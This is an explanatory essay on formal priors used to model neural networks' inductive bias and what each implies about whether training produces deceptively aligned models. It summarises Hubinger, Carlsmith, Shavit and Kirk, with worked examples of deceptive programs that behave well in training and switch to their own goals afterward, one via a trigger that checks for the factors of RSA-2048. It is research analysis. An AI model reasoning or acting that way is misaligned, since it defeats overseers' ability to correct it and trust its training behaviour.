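# Formal priors used to model deep learning's inductive bias, and what each implies about deceptive solutions

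## Why training data alone do not settle which model is learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to match the examples, so many different settings of the weights match them equally well but can produce different outputs on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever leads a training process to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as the factors other than the data that influence which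 solutions a network learns.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra in which a network is trained to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape perform identically in training but classify every swapped picture differently. Hubinger reports that trained networks consistently sort by colour, although the labels fit both rules equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, attribute the different classifications to differences in the networks' internal algorithms, which performance on the training set cannot reveal.

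Adding a few red examples of the "blue" shape to the training data would settle the colour question. Alignment researchers worry most about a case where more data may not settle the question.

### Deceptive models

A deceptive model performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it would pursue later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea as "deceptive alignment". The paper considers a learned model that searches for actions that score high on an internal objective. Training only forces that objective to agree with the intended one in situations that occur during training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things instead. Mazes with blue doors would expose this ordinary mismatch. Deceptive alignment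 is the special case in which the model has worked out what training rewards and earns the reward as a means to something else.

One illustration uses a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and only the first two runs count as training. If it heads for B during training, the training process changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can visit B in the remaining three. A robot that knows the rules and cares about all five runs therefore does best, by its own objective, to go to A during training and B afterward.

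Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to behave well temporarily as a deceptive strategy. The model's objective must extend across changes to its weights. The model must represent that training selects for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. If any one condition is missing, temporary good behaviour gains the model nothing. They separate whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

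Deception in this sense is different from saying false things. A language model that has seen programmers make the same bug repeatedly may reproduce it even when it could write the correct code, and Hubinger counts that as dishonesty without an ulterior goal. A model can also fail outside training without being deceptive. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a model that writes code which passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. Optimising an incomplete criterion is enough to produce that failure. A deceptive model, by contrast, does the training task properly and might say nothing false throughout training.

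Extra training examples may not rule out a deceptive model. An agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to run right, and varying the coin's position during training fixes that. But a deceptive model works out the correct behaviour from its knowledge of what training rewards, so it fetches the coin wherever the coin is. Hubinger explicitly assumes that training is so varied that any model with a high score must fully understand what its trainers want. Under that assumption, an honest model and a deceptive one behave identically throughout training, unless the trainers find an input that makes the deceptive model believe training has ended. Inductive bias then determines which of the two is learned.

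### Priors, and what they weight

To reason about inductive bias mathematically, theorists usually describe it by a prior, a weighting of possible solutions before any data come in. The data then eliminate every solution that does not fit, and the survivors keep their relative weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write this for a function f and a training set S without noise as

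P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(f) is the prior weight of f and P(S) is the total prior weight of all functions that fit. Since P(S) is the same for every survivor, any preference among them comes from the prior alone.

The formula works for any prior, but the choice of prior matters a good deal, as a task with only four possible inputs shows. Let the input be two binary digits, a and b. The training data map 00 to 0 and both 01 and 10 to 1. Two of the sixteen functions on four inputs fit these examples: OR, which outputs 1 on the missing input 11, and XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 0. Here are four priors applied to the same three examples.

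| What the prior weights | Rule | Share for OR | Share for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | All sixteen equal | 50% | 50% |
| Circuits | Weight halves with each extra gate | 89% | 11% |
| Programs | Weight halves with each extra bit | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Weight settings | Random weights in a single artificial neuron | 100% | 0% |

The circuit row counts only the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for each function. OR needs one gate and XOR needs four, so OR has eight times the prior weight of XOR.

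For the program row, suppose a tiny language with the symbols a, b, + and ×, at two bits each, and arithmetic modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). XOR is a + b, which takes three symbols (6 bits). The shortest way to write OR is a + b + a × b, which takes seven symbols (14 bits). This time the prior favors XOR, by a factor of 256, because OR needs eight more bits.

The neuron outputs 1 when ua + vb + c is above zero, where u, v and c are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. To fit the examples, it needs c ≤ 0, u + c > 0 and v + c > 0. The first and third conditions make v positive, so u + v + c is also positive and the neuron outputs 1 on the input 11. About one draw in 24 fits the data, and every draw that fits computes OR. No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR.

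These results depend on the choice of gates, language and architecture. If XOR is available as a gate, the two circuits tie. If the language has a symbol for OR, the two programs tie. A network with a second layer of neurons can compute either function. So "simpler solutions are more likely" becomes a prediction only when someone specifies what is being weighted, and in what language or architecture.

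### The assumption behind every prior, and its rival

A prior predicts the result of training only if training resembles a random draw from the prior, restricted to solutions that fit the training data. For weight settings, a procedure called Guess & Check does this literally. It picks all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and starts again until the network gets every one right. Nobody trains large networks this way, but the claim is that SGD arrives at each function about as often as Guess & Check would.

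Mingard and colleagues tested this by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. They compared the counts with an estimate of what random draws would give, and found the two close for several architectures on small standard datasets, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) had earlier reported a similar match. Such results provide limited evidence about deception, because Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on a fixed test set, however differently they work inside.

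Later tests that ran Guess & Check or estimated its outcome have disagreed. One study, limited to training sets of at most 32 examples, found that random draws generalise worse than SGD, while another with much more data found them about as good or better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) covers the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images and networks of roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. SGD's advantage over random draws generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile the earlier findings, though only for small networks on easy image tasks. The network's shape also seems to matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that Guess & Check generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases.

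Arguments about deceptive models often use a cruder form of the assumption. Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, assumes that between two programs with equal performance, training will usually pick the one the prior favours. If training instead draws a solution at random, weighted by the prior, the outcome depends on the combined weight of all the deceptive solutions relative to all the honest ones, and arguments that count possible goals apply.

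The alternative to modelling inductive bias with a formal prior is path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Suppose two internal mechanisms could do the same job. Whichever one SGD builds first removes most of the error, leaving little to drive learning of the other. The finished network then depends on which mechanism was quicker to learn, even if the slower one would have made a shorter program or a smaller circuit. In the extreme case, Hebbar and Hubinger write, inductive bias has no closed form, so one cannot tell which of two finished networks is likelier without following training stage by stage. At the opposite extreme, late training replaces early mechanisms, and the order of learning does not affect the result.

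Variation between training runs has been listed as a sign of path dependence, but it is weak evidence by itself, because repeated draws from a single prior also vary (the circuit prior above would produce XOR one time in nine). It would be stronger evidence if changing what the network learns early on changed how often each final solution appears.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes the same distinction between arguments about the path SGD takes and a "direct comparison" of classes of finished models. Formal priors belong to the direct comparison. Hubinger considered both high and low path dependence plausible and leaned slightly towards low, and some experiments favour each. The answer may also differ between training processes.

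### Four programs that fit the same data

Shavit sketched an honest program and two deceptive ones in a few lines of code each, and mentioned a table of stored answers as the alternative to any kind of search. The four programs below adapt those structures so they can be compared directly. Their numbers are invented to make the trade-offs easy to see.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps per run | Behaviour once training ends |
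|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-goal program | 200 | 1,000,000 | Carries on with the trained task |
| Derived-goal program | 20 | 4,000,000 | Pursues its own goal when the task no longer serves it |
| Check-and-switch program | 270 | 1,010,000 | Pursues its own goal when its test comes out positive |
| Lookup table | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | Has no answer for a new input |

The stored-goal program is the honest one. It contains the trained goal, which takes 200 bits to specify, and searches for actions that achieve it. In Shavit's version, the program stores a stand-in that agrees with the trained goal during training but might differ from it later. In the example here, the program stores the trained goal exactly.

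The derived-goal program is deceptive and stores only a 20-bit goal of its own. On every run, it works out that a world exists beyond the training environment, that it must get through training to affect that world, and that getting through training means doing the task. It also has to work out what the task is before it can do what the stored-goal program does straight away. This extra reasoning takes 3,000,000 of its 4,000,000 steps.

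The check-and-switch program is also deceptive, but it stores both goals and tests which situation it is in. It uses 270 bits: 200 for the trained goal, 20 for its own goal and 50 for the test. Running the test takes 10,000 steps. Shavit's example tests whether the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor when he wrote. No training example could have contained those factors, so none could have triggered the switch.

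The lookup table stores the answer to every training input and computes almost nothing.

The first three programs also need a search routine and considerable knowledge about the world. In Shavit's sketch, all three use the same routine, and even the honest program contains knowledge about the world outside training, because it helps with the task. The figures for these programs leave out these shared parts. The lookup table doesn't need them, so its figures are complete. The example assumes that the shared parts are much smaller than a billion bits.

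Leaving the machinery out assumes that honest and deceptive networks share it. A commenter on Shavit's post objected that nobody knows how to train a general search ability separately from its goal, as his code requires. If the two develop together in real networks, an honest network and a deceptive one may have quite different machinery, and it would no longer cancel out.

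## Program length: Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

One way to make "simpler" exact is to count the bits in a program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s, Solomonoff because he wanted a general theory of induction. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of a program p in bits and U(p) is its output on U. U is a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer if it receives a description of it. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f.

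*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

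### The Solomonoff prior

Suppose someone writes a program for U by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program p is 2^-|p|. The Solomonoff prior of x adds up these chances for every program that outputs x:

P(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all p with U(p) = x.

The sum is finite only if every program marks its own end. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows why, using a program that prints x and ignores anything written after it. There are 2^n ways to add n bits of junk, and each resulting program has 2^-n times the original's weight, so every value of n contributes the same amount and the total is infinite. If programs mark their own end, no program is the beginning of another, and the weights of all programs that halt add up to at most 1.

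P(x) is at least 2^-K(x), because the shortest program is one term in the sum. It can be larger. If a string has three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer, these seven give it a weight of 5 × 2^-K(x). The coding theorem limits how far this can go. There is a constant c such that, for every x,

2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c × 2^-K(x).

A string with very many long programs must also have a short one. Bédard's proof describes a machine that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight of the programs that produce each output. It assigns each output an address, with shorter addresses for outputs with more weight. A string with a total weight of 2^-50 gets a 51-bit address. That address and the machine's fixed instructions together form a program for the string, so K(x) cannot be much above 50.

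For a single output, then, it makes little difference whether we count only the shortest program that produces it or all such programs. The same is true of a function on a finite list of inputs, since its answers form a string. But the distinction matters for a class of functions, because many longer programs can add up. If 1,024 functions each need ten bits more than a rival, their combined weight is about the same as the rival's.

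### How much the choice of machine matters

K depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most some constant c that is the same for every x. This is because U can run V's programs with an interpreter for V placed in front of them. The shortest program on U is therefore no longer than the shortest on V plus the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. For example, the lengths of the shortest LISP and Python programs for a string never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Bédard grants that the constant may be large but points out that it is irrelevant for long enough strings.

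*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that the complexities reasonable machines assign to the same object would differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. He thought this would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically unique. But a few hundred bits are negligible only next to something as long as a novel.

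They are not negligible for the four programs introduced earlier. On U, the derived-goal program is 180 bits shorter than the stored-goal program, which gives the deceptive program 2^180, or about 10^54, times the weight of the honest one. We can build another machine, V, from U. V reads one bit. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. If it is 1, V first loads the 200-bit description of the trained goal into memory for the rest of the program to use. The stored-goal program shrinks from 200 bits to 1, and the check-and-switch program from 270 to 71. The derived-goal program doesn't use the description, so it grows from 20 bits to 21. On V, the honest program is therefore the shortest by 20 bits, which makes it about a million times as likely as the derived-goal program. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because no complexity has changed by much more than 200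 bits. The lookup table, at a billion bits, has negligible weight on both machines.

One could object that V is contrived. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar machine, ordinary except that one very short program makes it print a chosen long string. The paper treats such machines as artificial constructions to avoid, and looks for a set of natural programming languages that agree more closely. But it is hard to say in general what makes a machine natural. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to assign probabilities to machines, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard for others to imitate. He proved that no such probabilities exist for the set of all machines, and suggests that any other attempt to remove the constants must fail too, although restricting the set might remove some of the dependence on the machine.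 *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) points out that, on finite data, one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity.

In ordinary prediction, this matters less as data accumulate, because a hypothesis that starts with an unfair advantage of 200 bits loses it after enough bad predictions. But if an honest model and a deceptive one behave identically in training, the data never reduce the advantage one has over the other.

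The best-known theorem supporting the prior is loose in the same way. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls 2^-K(x) "a rigorous form of Occam's razor" and shows that it gives every object at least as much weight as any computable prior, up to a constant factor. For a prior that takes 300 bits to describe, that factor is around 2^300, far larger than the gap between the honest and deceptive programs.

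### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) is a method for choosing between hypotheses that Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onward, with Kolmogorov's work as one inspiration. In its simplest, two-part version, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. If H assigns probabilities to the data, the second term is −log₂ P(D | H). If H simply predicts an answer for each input, the second term only has to correct its errors.

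In this example, a sender and receiver both have the same 1,024 inputs, and the sender must transmit each input's label, which is 0 or 1. The code for a rule's errors uses 10 bits to state how many there are and 10 bits to locate each one. The rule lengths are invented.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of labels | 1,024 | 0 | 10 | 1,034 |
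| Pure rule that covers every case | 300 | 0 | 10 | 310 |
| Short rule with exceptions | 30 | 8 | 90 | 120 |
| Very crude rule with exceptions | 10 | 100 | 1,010 | 1,020 |

MDL chooses the short rule even though it gets eight labels wrong, because making it perfect would add 270 bits to the rule and remove only 80 bits of corrections. With four times as much data and the same error rate, the choice reverses. The short rule then makes 32 errors among 4,096 inputs, each location takes 12 bits, and the rule with its corrections takes 426 bits. The pure rule takes only 312 bits if it still gets everything right. Grünwald makes the general point that MDL may choose more complex hypotheses as data accumulate.

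The table also shows how MDL differs from Kolmogorov complexity. K allows any program, and nobody can compute it. Practical MDL uses a restricted code, such as one for polynomials, so that one can find the shortest description. But some regular data will then look irregular, because the code has no short way to express the pattern. The code also affects the totals in smaller ways. For example, about 15 of the 90 bits for eight errors encode the order in which the sender lists them, and a better code would save those bits.

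K also has no natural division into a hypothesis and errors. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that if K itself supplies the code lengths, a hypothesis that permits only the observed data always reaches the minimum total length, by encoding everything in the hypothesis. To separate a rule from its exceptions, one must also require the hypothesis to be simple.

Choosing a code for hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior. If the code length L(H) is −log₂ of the prior weight of H, the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable given the data. Among solutions that fit the data perfectly, L(H) alone determines which one is preferred. Grünwald calls L(H) the problematic part of two-part MDL, since the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Later versions of MDL avoid this problem by giving a single code to a whole family of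 hypotheses, such as all third-degree polynomials. This helps in choosing between families, but it doesn't rank two networks with the same architecture that fit the data equally well, which is the comparison that matters for deceptive models.

Grünwald also insists that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Using description length to predict what SGD will find adds an empirical claim that MDL does not depend on.

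### What short programs look like

A prior based on program length favours programs that reuse instructions, with loops or subroutines for example. Changing the count in Grünwald's loop from 2,500 to 2,500,000 makes the output a thousand times longer but adds only about ten bits to the program. If a program needs the same 500-bit subroutine in ten places, ten copies take 5,000 bits, whereas one copy and ten 20-bit calls take 700.

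A general rule is often shorter than a restricted one, because the restriction takes bits to state. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines training a model to predict perfect spheres bouncing in a fixed cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their near neighbours. One program checks every pair of spheres for a collision. Another checks only nearby pairs, so it also needs a definition of "nearby" and a way to track which spheres are near each other. Both fit the training data. Hubinger argues that a simplicity prior should favour the general rule, which still works when the spheres begin to mix and spheres that were once far apart collide. A penalty on run time would instead favour the program that checks only nearby pairs.

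Which rule is shorter depends on the language, as the invariance theorem suggests. "Every pair" is easy to write in an ordinary programming language, but the local rule could well be shorter in a language whose basic operations act only on neighbouring cells of a grid.

Neither K nor the Solomonoff prior penalizes computation. With 1,000 spheres, the general program checks 499,500 pairs at every step, but this does not reduce its weight. Hubinger's example from physics is quantum mechanics, which is compact to specify but notoriously hard to simulate. Among the four programs, the derived-goal program takes 3,000,000 extra steps per run, and these do not reduce its weight either.

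### Why one cannot read program length off a network

Bédard's proof that K is uncomputable supposes that some program can compute it. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. The number one million takes about 40 bits to write. If the other instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,040 bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program under a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

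One can still approach K from above, by running every program for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. At any moment some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. Compressing a network therefore gives an upper bound on K, and some guarantees about test error use compressed size in this way. Lower bounds are much harder to get. Chaitin proved that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a value that the axioms cannot prove K(x) exceeds for any string x. In Bédard's illustration, if the axioms of standard set theory had a complexity of 5,000 bits, set theory could not prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, even though nearly all of them do.

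MDL avoids this problem but needs a code for the weights. The simplest code uses the same number of bits for every weight, say 16. Every network with a million weights then takes 16 million bits, so the code doesn't favor any of them over the others. A code that does favor some networks can assign different lengths to networks that compute the same function. In many networks, one can triple the weights going into a neuron and divide those coming out by three without changing any output. A code that uses fewer bits for repeated values may give the original and rescaled networks different lengths, even though K(f) is the same for both.

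Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested one such code on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The code is short when many weights cluster around a few shared values. The task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained one network from random weights to minimise its code length plus a penalty for its errors. They built another by hand, compiling a short program into weights. Both got every training example right. The trained network's weights took about 2.8 million bits to encode, and the hand-built network's took about 870. On strings longer than those in training, the trained network was right 60.4% of the time and the hand-built one was always right.

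The 2.8 million bits are the length of those particular weights under that particular code, and the function they compute may have a far shorter program. Even so, a solution with a much shorter code existed, and training missed it even though code length was part of the training objective. In a smaller experiment, Shaw and colleagues identified one likely cause, which was that the code's separate clusters merged into one. This result comes from one simple task, but it is a reason not to assume that training finds the shortest solution just because one exists.

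Shaw and colleagues also prove that there are codes for Transformers whose minimum description length comes within a constant of the ideal based on K as the networks grow. Musat relates K(f) to the smallest weights with which one kind of network can compute f. Both results concern the best possible weights, which ordinary training may never reach.

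## The argument that the shortest program is deceptive, and the replies

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that if training favours the solution with the shortest program, that solution would probably be a deceptive model. Hubinger makes this argument for low path dependence, where the order of learning has little effect on the result. He reaches the same conclusion for high path dependence through a separate argument about the steps that training would have to take.

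He pictures a model as having three parts: a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a planner that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. He doubts that real networks divide up so neatly, but expects the conclusions to apply to them anyway.

1. Training is so demanding that any model with a high score must understand the world, including what its trainers want, and must plan well. The world model and planner therefore take about the same number of bits in every such model.
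2. An honest model must also contain the intended goal, either in full or as a pointer. A pointer is an instruction to pursue whatever a particular part of the world model describes.
3. A deceptive model can have any goal, as long as it concerns the long term. Its planner works out that doing the training task will serve that goal, and its world model supplies the details of the task.
4. The shortest long-term goal is shorter than the intended goal, and shorter than a correct pointer to it, at least when the intended goal is complicated.

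It follows that the shortest model is deceptive. Hubinger illustrates this with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, about people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. There is only one way to be Jesus, but there are many ways to be Luther, because there are many equivalent Bibles and many equivalent ways of understanding them. A Pascal could care about anything, so a search for the simplest follower has even more Pascals to choose from.

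Whether the shortest program is deceptive depends on how complicated the trained goal is. The honest model gets longer as trainers ask for more complicated behaviour, while the deceptive model stays about the same length, so Hubinger expects deception to win eventually. But if the trained goal in the running example took 15 bits instead of 200, the honest program would be five bits shorter than the derived-goal program and 32 times as likely.

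### Scoring the four programs

With the trained goal at 200 bits, the Solomonoff prior gives these weights:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight relative to the stored-goal program |
|---|---|---|
| Derived-goal program (deceptive) | 20 | 2^180, or about 10^54 |
| Stored-goal program (honest) | 200 | 1 |
| Check-and-switch program (deceptive) | 270 | 2^-70, or about 10^-21 |
| Lookup table | 1,000,000,000 | Roughly 2^-1,000,000,000 |

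The prior favours the derived-goal program because it leaves out the trained goal, not because it is deceptive. The check-and-switch program is also deceptive, but it is 70 bits longer than the honest program because it stores the trained goal as well as its own.

The table includes only one derived-goal program, although there would be one for every long-term goal. Hubinger uses the shortest member of each class to stand for the whole class. This is usually a fair approximation: another 1,024 long-term goals of 30 bits each would add only one bit to the deceptive lead. There is also a ceiling. If no goal's code is the beginning of another's, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1. An honest program with a 200-bit goal therefore cannot be more than 200 bits behind all the derived-goal programs combined, however many there are. (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject arguments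 from counting possible goals altogether.)

Hubinger measures the gap in bits of extra selection pressure that trainers would have to apply to get an honest model. Ten bits might be manageable, but 10,000 could require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't estimate the number, but in a reply to a comment on the talk, he wrote that he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits, in either direction, for almost any training setup.

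### What is in the weights and what is in the activations

A member of Hubinger's audience objected that a deceptive model has to be longer than an honest one, because it has its own goal, an understanding of the trained goal, and a plan that connects them. Hubinger replied that the deceptive model needs more computation but not a longer description.

His answer relies on the difference between weights and activations. The weights stay fixed when the network runs, whereas activations are temporary numbers that the network computes for each input and then discards. Weights correspond roughly to a program's text, and activations to its working memory. A short program can print a million digits of pi, which take up memory while it runs but don't make the program longer. Similarly, the derived-goal program computes the trained goal on each run instead of storing it in its weights. This takes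 extra run time, which this prior ignores.

This argument assumes that the derivation needs no instructions of its own. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a deceptive model has to reason about why a high score is useful and when to stop cooperating, which might take extra weights. In the running example, if this reasoning took 100 bits of instructions, the deceptive program's lead would fall from 180 bits to 80, and if it took more than 180 bits, the honest program would be shorter. Hubinger thinks a capable planner already works out intermediate goals as part of any hard task, so it can use the same machinery to work out the goal of scoring well.

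The two models may not have the same planner, though. A deceptive model must plan beyond the end of training, while an honest one might only need to plan to the end of its current task. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student in machine learning who commented on the talk, suggested that an honest model could therefore use a less sophisticated planner and world model. Any bits this saved would reduce the deceptive model's lead.

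### The pointer objection

Kirk's main objection is that an honest model could pick out its final goal by the same method a deceptive model uses to pick out what the trainers want. A deceptive model needs such a method because, to do well in training, it must aim its planner at what they want, even if only as a means to something else. Each model would then contain a short reference to something in its world model, and the two references might be about equally long. If the honest program in the running example could refer to the trained goal in 25 bits, its disadvantage would shrink from 180 bits to five, and the derived-goal program would be only 32 times as likely as the honest one.

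Hubinger replies, in a passage Kirk quotes, that the deceptive model can build its pointer at run time, whereas the honest model must have it "hardcoded". The talk explains why a hardcoded pointer could be long. A duckling can find its mother with the short rule "whatever I see first", but the rule fails if it sees a human first. A model could similarly learn to do what a certain person says, what the head of the company says, or what a certain computer records. These usually agree, but Hubinger assumes training so varied that it eventually includes cases where they differ. The honest model's pointer must be detailed enough to get all those cases right. The deceptive model doesn't need this detail, because it has a reason to find out what training rewards and to correct its own mistakes about it.

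Kirk replied that an honest model could also do this work at run time. Both models could contain a procedure that works out what training rewards. The honest model would take the output of that procedure as its final goal, and the deceptive model would use it as a means to some other goal. (The honest model would then also take about as long to run as the deceptive one.)

After a conversation with Hubinger, Kirk wrote that he now agreed with him for the case where program length is the only consideration. In that case, the shortest world model might be little more than the laws of physics, with the planner working out everything else at run time. There would then be no stored concept of the trained goal to point to. The only very short goal they knew of that would reliably produce good behaviour in training was an arbitrary one, from which the planner would infer that deception was useful.

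This answers the version of the objection in which both models store the concept of the trained goal, but less clearly the version with a run-time procedure. Even with a world model of pure physics, the deceptive program must work out at run time what training rewards. If it keeps the result in one identifiable place, a few more instructions could make that result the final goal. If the result is scattered through a long search, picking it out could take many bits. The size of the deceptive program's advantage depends on which case holds for the shortest program, and the exchange between Kirk and Hubinger doesn't settle that.

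A world model of pure physics is also a poor description of current networks. A later comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that the analysis needs updating because today's models learn from human text before developers train them further. Such a model already stores many of the concepts its trainers use. This makes Kirk's original objection more relevant, because a pointer can refer to those stored concepts.

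### How many bits a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith starts from the same observation, that any capable model will have a concept of what its trainers want, and asks how much a simpler goal would simplify the model as a whole. He first distinguishes two meanings of "simple" that can differ and that he thinks Hubinger sometimes conflates. One is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to carry out the algorithm.

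Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters an algorithm uses, because training has a clearer reason to keep that number low. A network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other computation that raises the score. He is less convinced by the idea that SGD must prefer simple goals because it prefers simple explanations. Simple explanations tend to be right about the world, which could be part of why SGD works so well. But unless there are objective moral facts, no goal is the true one, so a preference for simple goals would not improve accuracy in the same way.

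He then estimates an upper bound on the saving. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If honesty takes a million and the simplest deceptive goal takes one, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

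Even this overstates the saving, since a deceptive model has to represent honesty anyway to imitate it. The relevant quantity is the complexity added by turning a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery.

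A deceptive model could still have a shorter pointer. Carlsmith imagines the concepts in a numbered database, with the trained goal at location 12,634 and some goals that would motivate deception among the first 100 locations. Writing 12,634 takes 14 bits and writing a number up to 100 takes at most seven, so the deceptive model saves at least seven bits. For a more general limit, he supposes the database has 2^50 concepts, which an efficient code can represent with no more than 50 bits each on average. If the honest model's goal has a code of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a deceptive model could save at most 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. Carlsmith considers this very small, although he cautions that the details would be tricky to work out.

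The importance of a 50-bit saving depends on the prior. As a share of the network, it is one part in twenty billion. But under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight, whatever the program's total length, so the saving makes the deceptive model 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely as the honest one. If training follows this prior exactly, the deceptive model is therefore still heavily favoured on Carlsmith's estimate. The estimate is a stronger reply if training favours simplicity only because spare parameters are useful, since 50 spare parameters would hardly change the score of a trillion-parameter network.

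### What kind of goal the argument predicts

If program length alone decides the outcome, it also decides which goal a deceptive model has. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest possible long-term goal. The argument would then predict a model with that goal, even if its training was entirely about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, and notes that most stories about deceptive models give them goals connected to their training, such as getting gold forever. One could reply that a network can more easily use a concept as a goal if the concept is important in training. But this would also make the trained goal easier to use, since little else is as important in training.

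A deceptive model behaves well in training to protect its goal from change. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal is not the simplest will lose it however well it behaves, and so has no reason to pretend. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answered that the model need not think that its behaviour causes its goal to survive. It could reason that it might turn out to be the model that inductive bias favours, and that it should also score well in case it is. Carlsmith doubts that a model would reason this way if it could tell that its goal was not the simplest. This objection doesn't apply to a model that already has the simplest goal, which is the one the prior picks out.

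### Deceptive agents inside the Solomonoff prior

An older argument also links short programs with deception, but it concerns prediction with the Solomonoff prior itself. Paul Christiano published it in 2016, and Mark Xu expanded on it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). An ideal predictor would take every program that matches the observations so far, weight it by this prior, and combine the programs' predictions.

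*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where a predictor might be useful. People give the predictor a stream of bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. If the predictor works, people can learn the person's conclusions right away and act on them.

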